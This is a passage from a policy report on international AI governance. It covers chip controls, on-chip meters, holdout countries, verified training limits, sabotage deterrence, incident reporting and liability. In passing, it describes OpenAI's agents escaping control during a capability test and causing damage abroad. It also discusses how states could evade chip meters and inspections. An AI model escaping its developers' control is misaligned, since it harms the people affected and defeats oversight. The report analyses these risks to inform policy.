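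Running costs have also been falling. Gomes cites Stanford's *2025 AI Index Report*, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This figure is for older capabilities, but today's frontier models will also be old in a few years.

Even after a model's weights are stolen, chip controls limit how many copies a country can run at once. This limit is more useful if an uncertified country wants thousands of agents to do AI research continuously or attack many targets at the same time, but it does little to stop one person using one model, as in the attack on the Mexican government. Protecting weights against theft would do more to prevent that kind of attack than restricting chips.

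### Controls built into chips

Export controls stop applying once chips are sold, so they do not reveal whether a buyer passed its chips on, rented them out or combined many weaker chips to do the work of restricted ones. Engineers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves, so that a certified country could sell them abroad and still limit how buyers use them.

Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms from ready to use to speculative. The most ready ones mostly use records that cloud companies already keep, such as hours of chip use and electricity consumption. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from signals like these with 95 per cent accuracy, but the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything. No one has systematically tested the method against customers who are.

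A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool. In one design, each chip has 10,000 small security blocks, which allow a set amount of computation and then require a new licence. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on an H100, or half a per cent. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to check everything that enters or leaves the chip. A cheaper option would adapt the counters that H100s already have, but these are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

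No working prototype of an on-chip meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that enough of the chips would come into use after another four years. The total is five and a half to eight years, longer than the hundredfold barrier lasts at any of the rates in the table. Even at the threefold rate, the computing needed for a given capability would have fallen more than 400-fold in that time. Enforcement would then have to cover much smaller training runs, including runs on old chips without meters.

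A government might also be able to open the chips and disable the meters. Ansari argues that meters should meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, which requires that tampering leave evidence rather than that it be impossible. This standard works if inspectors can visit the chips. A holdout would probably not let them in, so meters suit countries that accept some inspection better than those that refuse it. Buyers may also avoid a chip that a foreign government can switch off, particularly if they can get one without this feature from China.

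### Whether denial buys safety or a rival supply chain

Critics argue that withholding chips and models moves dangerous work elsewhere instead of stopping it. Gomes extends his warning about unmonitored copies of models to chips, since buyers who are cut off turn to smugglers and offshore cloud companies. A country that loses access to foreign chips also has a strong reason to make its own.

How much this matters depends on how much the ban speeds up the growth of the country's own industry. Suppose a country buys 100,000 chips a year from abroad and makes 20,000. Its own production grows by 20 per cent a year if sales continue, and by 60 per cent if they stop, because it then invests heavily. The table uses these invented numbers to show how many new chips the country gets each year, in thousands.

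| Year | Sales continue | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 129 | 51 |
| 5 | 141 | 131 |
| 6 | 150 | 210 |

Over the six years, the ban reduces the country's total supply from about 800,000 chips to 530,000, which would slow its AI developers considerably. But in year six the country gets more chips than it would have with trade, and because all its suppliers are domestic, exporters can no longer threaten to cut it off. If restrictions on chipmaking machines held the growth of its chip production to 20 per cent, it would make only 50,000 chips in year six, and the ban would still be effective.

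Supporters of denial can accept most of these points and still favour it. If the most dangerous period comes in the next few years, a country's chip supply in year six matters less than its supply in years one to three. Denial also needs no cooperation from the excluded government, so it is one of the few measures that can affect a great power unwilling to negotiate. China might have pursued self-sufficiency in chips anyway, in which case continued sales would have given its developers more computing power without preserving much leverage.

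China cannot end the American controls by regulating its developers, which is their greatest weakness as a safety measure. They give its government no reason to adopt safety rules and a strong reason to replace American suppliers. A certification regime could deny chips to uncertified countries while pressing them to regulate by offering chips in return. But under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, a certified country might still be refused chips on other grounds. If China expected that, its incentives would be the same as they are now.

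## Countries that stay outside and measures that could reach them

A certification regime would probably begin without some of the countries that matter most. Its members could make their own developers much safer, but most of the remaining danger would then come from developers in countries outside the regime.

### How much risk two holdouts leave

Suppose ten developers are each capable of causing a global catastrophe. If p is a developer's chance of causing one in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

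1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

The table uses invented numbers. Eight of the ten developers work in countries that join the regime, where regulation cuts their risk by a factor of ten. The other two work in countries that stay outside it.

| | Each of the eight | Each of the two outside | At least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| Regime, holdouts unchanged | 0.1% | 1% | 2.8% |
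| Regime, isolation makes holdouts riskier | 0.1% | 3% | 6.7% |

The regime removes about 70 per cent of the risk even with two developers outside it. Those two account for about 2 of the remaining 2.8 percentage points. Bringing one of them up to the members' standard would lower the total to 1.9 per cent, while making all eight members perfectly safe would lower it only to 2.0 per cent.

If isolation triples the risk from the countries that stay outside, the regime loses more than half of its benefit. A risk of about 4.5 per cent from each of these countries would cancel the whole benefit.

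These results depend on all ten developers being equally capable. Suppose instead that two leaders have a 4 per cent chance each and the other eight have 0.25 per cent each, which gives nearly the same total without a regime. A tenfold cut among the members then leaves a total of 1.4 per cent if both leaders join and two of the others stay out, but 8.0 per cent if the two leaders stay out and the other eight join.

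Failures may not be independent either, because developers copy one another's methods and could share a flaw. In the extreme case, whatever causes a careful developer to fail also causes every riskier one to fail, so the total risk equals that of the riskiest developer. That would be 1 per cent with or without the regime, or 3 per cent with it if isolation made the holdouts riskier.

The calculation also ignores any protection one developer gives others. A leading developer could use its models to find and repair software flaws before a holdout's models exploited them. If this halved the risk from the two outside, the total would drop from 2.8 to 1.8 per cent.

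### Whether isolation makes a holdout more dangerous

There seems to be no study of whether cutting off a country makes its AI developers more dangerous, so the tripling in the table rests on argument. An excluded developer could move out of inspectors' sight, as tankers do when Western ports turn them away. Its government may expect hostility whatever it does, and so encourage the developer to work faster and more secretly.

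Members of a treaty can choose how much contact to keep with countries that stay outside it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would deny chips to countries that do not join, but let them rent chips in member states, where inspectors could monitor their use. Members could also forbid these rentals, as the draft's commentary notes, but they would then be less likely to notice a dangerous project early.

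Isolation can also reduce the danger, because a developer without enough chips can't build a system it might lose control of. Even if isolation tripled the yearly risk from a capable developer, it would help overall if it cut the chance of the developer becoming capable to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. Isolation might make a holdout safer for a few years, while it lacks chips, and more dangerous once it has its own supply.

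A widely supported treaty can still leave important countries outside. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers. They consider a similar result unacceptable for superintelligence because they think a single superintelligence could be as destructive as a large nuclear war.

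A holdout can also weaken members' commitment to an agreement. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit AI training, and that a country outside the agreement then acquires enough chips to catch up. Since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, he recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice. This would help them stay ahead of the holdout, but one country's progress could then end the limits everywhere.

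Market exclusion acts on a country's trade. Several other measures act on the dangerous work itself or on the harm it does.

| Measure | Could it change what a holdout does? | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on training | Only through denial, sanctions or force | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Threatened sabotage | Yes, if the holdout believes the threat | Good intelligence about its projects |
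| A narrow treaty on extreme risks | Only if the offer persuades it to join | Something the holdout wants |
| Incident notification | Very little | A government willing to report accidents |
| Liability for cross-border harm | A little | A court with jurisdiction and a defendant who can pay |
| Defences at home | No, but they reduce the harm | Money and time |

### Verified limits on training

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

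Members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. A group of 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a developer would gain little by staying just under the limit.

Because these rules apply to training, they would cover a developer that never sells its models, whereas the EU's AI Act may not. But they would not be enough for long, because at the rates of progress estimated earlier, developers could within one to four years use only 10^24 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training.

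Members would check the research ban through interviews, auditors placed inside high-risk organisations and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Tracking these people will reveal less as AI systems do more of the research.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that inspectors could already count chips in data centres and install cameras to show that none leave. Most of the other methods they review need years of development. They also warn that a government could spread a forbidden training run across many data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

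One of the more promising proposals is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Groups that are training a model together must exchange far more data than a group answering users' questions, which sends and receives little more than text. A slow connection would therefore hold up training without much affecting ordinary use.

Rivals would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed.

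A weakness of the draft treaty is that the United States or China could block inspections of its own sites. A country that suspected a secret project could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. If either blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

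#### Enforcement against countries that have not signed

Under the draft treaty, members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. If they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, they would normally begin with trade or economic sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A country that used force would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the treaty to justify taking territory.

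Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. The Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a country training a model on its own soil has not attacked anyone. It would also face force under a treaty it had never accepted.

Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but the country under attack would have made no such promise. If it had nuclear weapons, the risk of retaliation might deter members from taking the last steps of the ladder.

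The monitoring could also help governments control their citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few company leaders would threaten freedom more. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty, and suggest starting with easier steps that build confidence.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Even without a treaty, governments might threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Countries that expected this would have a reason to hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

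*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could damage it.

This threat can reach a developer that has no exports and whose country has signed no agreement. Critics doubt that governments could use it reliably. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that it is unclear which AI work should provoke an attack, that outsiders could not monitor whether a rival was doing that work, and that sabotage might not stop the rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes.

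OpenAI's experience supports these doubts. Its staff had early warnings and still did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information than they did.

False alarms would be a serious problem even for a good agency. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of crossing the line in a given year. The agency would detect this 80 per cent of the time, and would have a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a year when the rival had done nothing wrong. The chance of a correct alarm in any year is then 1.6 per cent and the chance of a false one 4.9 per cent, so about three in four alarms would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack rivals that had kept to the rules.

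*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the main players already believe in it, and that better chips and methods would probably make deterrence temporary. The paper points out that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so a fair comparison has to count that risk for both options.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI endangered their survival, and that planning could make those threats more stable. This is a good argument for the United States and China to discuss their red lines in advance, but it is less useful to countries that could not credibly threaten either of them.

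Deterrence also works poorly against accidents. OpenAI was trying to measure its models' abilities when it lost control of its agents, and the test would not have looked like an attempt to dominate the world. A more serious accident could begin the same way, without the developer doing anything a rival had warned against.

Physical attacks can harm bystanders too. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, describes strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026. The attackers justified the strikes by saying the centres supported an enemy's military operations. The resulting outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

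### A narrow treaty on extreme risks

Stauffacher proposes a treaty that would leave most AI policy to national governments. Its binding rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily in areas such as testing methods.

He models his proposal on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common rules for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system but continued to supervise other banks as they wished. He argues that countries give up little real sovereignty by agreeing to prevent disasters that would ruin all their plans. The same rules would apply to American, Chinese and European AI models, and he thinks this would help rivals accept them.

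The treaty would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations that also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Governments might find this range easy to accept because existing rules already use similar figures. The South Korean and Chinese frameworks both refer to about 10^26, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

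But the range looks too high, because the treaty would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, however dangerous they were. Stauffacher does call for regular reviews of the threshold because he expects computing power to become a weaker guide to ability. A safer rule would cover any model that passed either the computing test or the ability test, instead of requiring both.

Stauffacher would attract members by combining the safety rules with help getting access to AI. Poorer countries could adapt open models to their own languages and needs, share regional computing centres and use open models built with public money. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not keep that promise, so he wants the help to come early and be properly funded.

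This could bring in many of the 118 countries that, according to a UN advisory body he cites, take part in none of the major international AI initiatives. It would also stop some of them from seeing the treaty as an attempt to protect the leaders' advantage. But most of these countries have no frontier developer, and a holdout with its own frontier models needs the help less.

The help could also increase some risks. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so the members would have to decide which models were safe to publish. A narrow treaty also still has the problem of inspection, because a rule against losing control of a powerful model has little effect unless somebody can check how a great power's developers train and test their models.

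### Incident notification and the US–China talks

Governments can warn one another about AI accidents even if they agree on little else. A country that stays outside could give these warnings without a certificate, and other countries would lose nothing by listening. An early warning gives a victim time to close a security hole or disconnect a system.

The parties need to agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. GCSP suggests a deadline of about 72 hours, similar to the one in New York's AI law. Reportable incidents would include the theft of a model's weights, cyberattacks by AI systems that cause harm, and a significant loss of control.

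In the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, a 72-hour reporting deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the breach would have meant a warning by day 57 instead of on day 83. But OpenAI did not record it until day 54, so faster detection would have helped more than faster reporting.

Notification does not prevent the first failure. It also requires a government to admit a mistake that a rival might exploit, and the rival might suspect that the reported accident was an attack.

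#### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed limits on AI in May but signed nothing.

The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House that month, while Trump resisted new limits.

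ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements after that summit. The governments promised further talks on risks and benefits by the end of November, as well as the incident channel. The sentences about the channel do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

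Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how this would work. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

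None of these reported agreements limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel could still be useful if an American or Chinese system attacked the other country by mistake, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the channel connects only those two governments, so Australia and Germany, where OpenAI's agents did some of their damage, would still depend on the developer or the American government to tell them about an incident.

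### State responsibility and liability

A country that suffers harm from a foreign AI system could seek compensation from the government that failed to prevent it. International law does not normally treat a private company's acts as those of its government, but a government can be responsible for failing to control dangerous activities on its territory. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal awarded compensation and required limits on the smelter's future emissions.

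That case went ahead because both governments had agreed to arbitration. A holdout could refuse, and international courts generally cannot hear a case against a country that has not accepted their jurisdiction. The harmed country would also have to show where the AI system came from and what the other government should have done about it.

Victims can sue the developer instead, but national courts are often badly suited to cases that cross borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the dispute raised questions about which country's courts and laws should apply. These questions are harder when a local company builds a product on a foreign developer's open model, because several companies may share the blame.

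Tran looks at how other industries handle such harm. Under strict liability, victims do not need to prove that a company was careless. Nuclear liability systems can direct all claims to one company and require it to carry insurance, with governments paying some of the cost above a limit. A similar fund for AI could pay victims in several countries without waiting for courts to divide the blame. Tran doubts that rival governments will easily agree on one, and asks why taxpayers should cover the risks of private AI companies.

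Liability can also encourage developers to prevent harm, but less so as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If it thinks only of its own money, it will spend at most $1 billion on removing a risk that costs the world 100 times as much.

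Liability is therefore more useful for frequent, moderate accidents such as data breaches. Compulsory insurance could strengthen it, since an insurer might refuse to cover a careless developer. But a developer in a holdout country might have no insurance and no assets that a foreign court could seize. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be no working court to hear the claim.

### Defences at home

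A government can reduce the harm from foreign AI without cooperation from the country where the harm starts. In the shielded-share model, an import ban leaves an expected harm of r × s, where s is the harm that arrives by routes other than imports. Home defences lower s, and halving s would halve the remaining expected harm, whether it came from a holdout or a certified country.

Better security would have helped in several of the 2026 incidents. Unlike the Australian government, Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself and could start responding. Governments can fix known flaws, separate public websites from private records and monitor their networks for unusual activity. These measures also protect against criminals using stolen or downloaded models, whom a treaty between governments may not reach.

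AI can help defenders find software flaws, but systems stay vulnerable until the repairs are installed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to keep an advantage against critical infrastructure partly because its operators are slow to update old software. If attackers can use a flaw within a day and a hospital takes 60 days to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, even if the software company publishes the repair immediately.

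Pandemic preparedness works against natural diseases as well as engineered ones. Governments can monitor for new outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every week, a country that responds three weeks sooner has an eighth as many to contain. These measures would be worth the money for many countries even if nobody ever used AI to design a pathogen.

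Home defences raise few objections about sovereignty and, if purely defensive, carry little risk of escalation. Their main limits are cost and effectiveness. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could be enough against superintelligence. They expect some weapons, possibly biological ones, to remain much cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, there may first be a period when attackers can use AI to break into important systems that nobody has yet secured.

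Poorer countries would find it hardest to pay for these defences. Stauffacher notes that many of them are already in debt distress and most have no dedicated AI regulator. They also often run government services, banks and health records on foreign computer systems that they do not own or control, so they depend on other countries to secure those systems.
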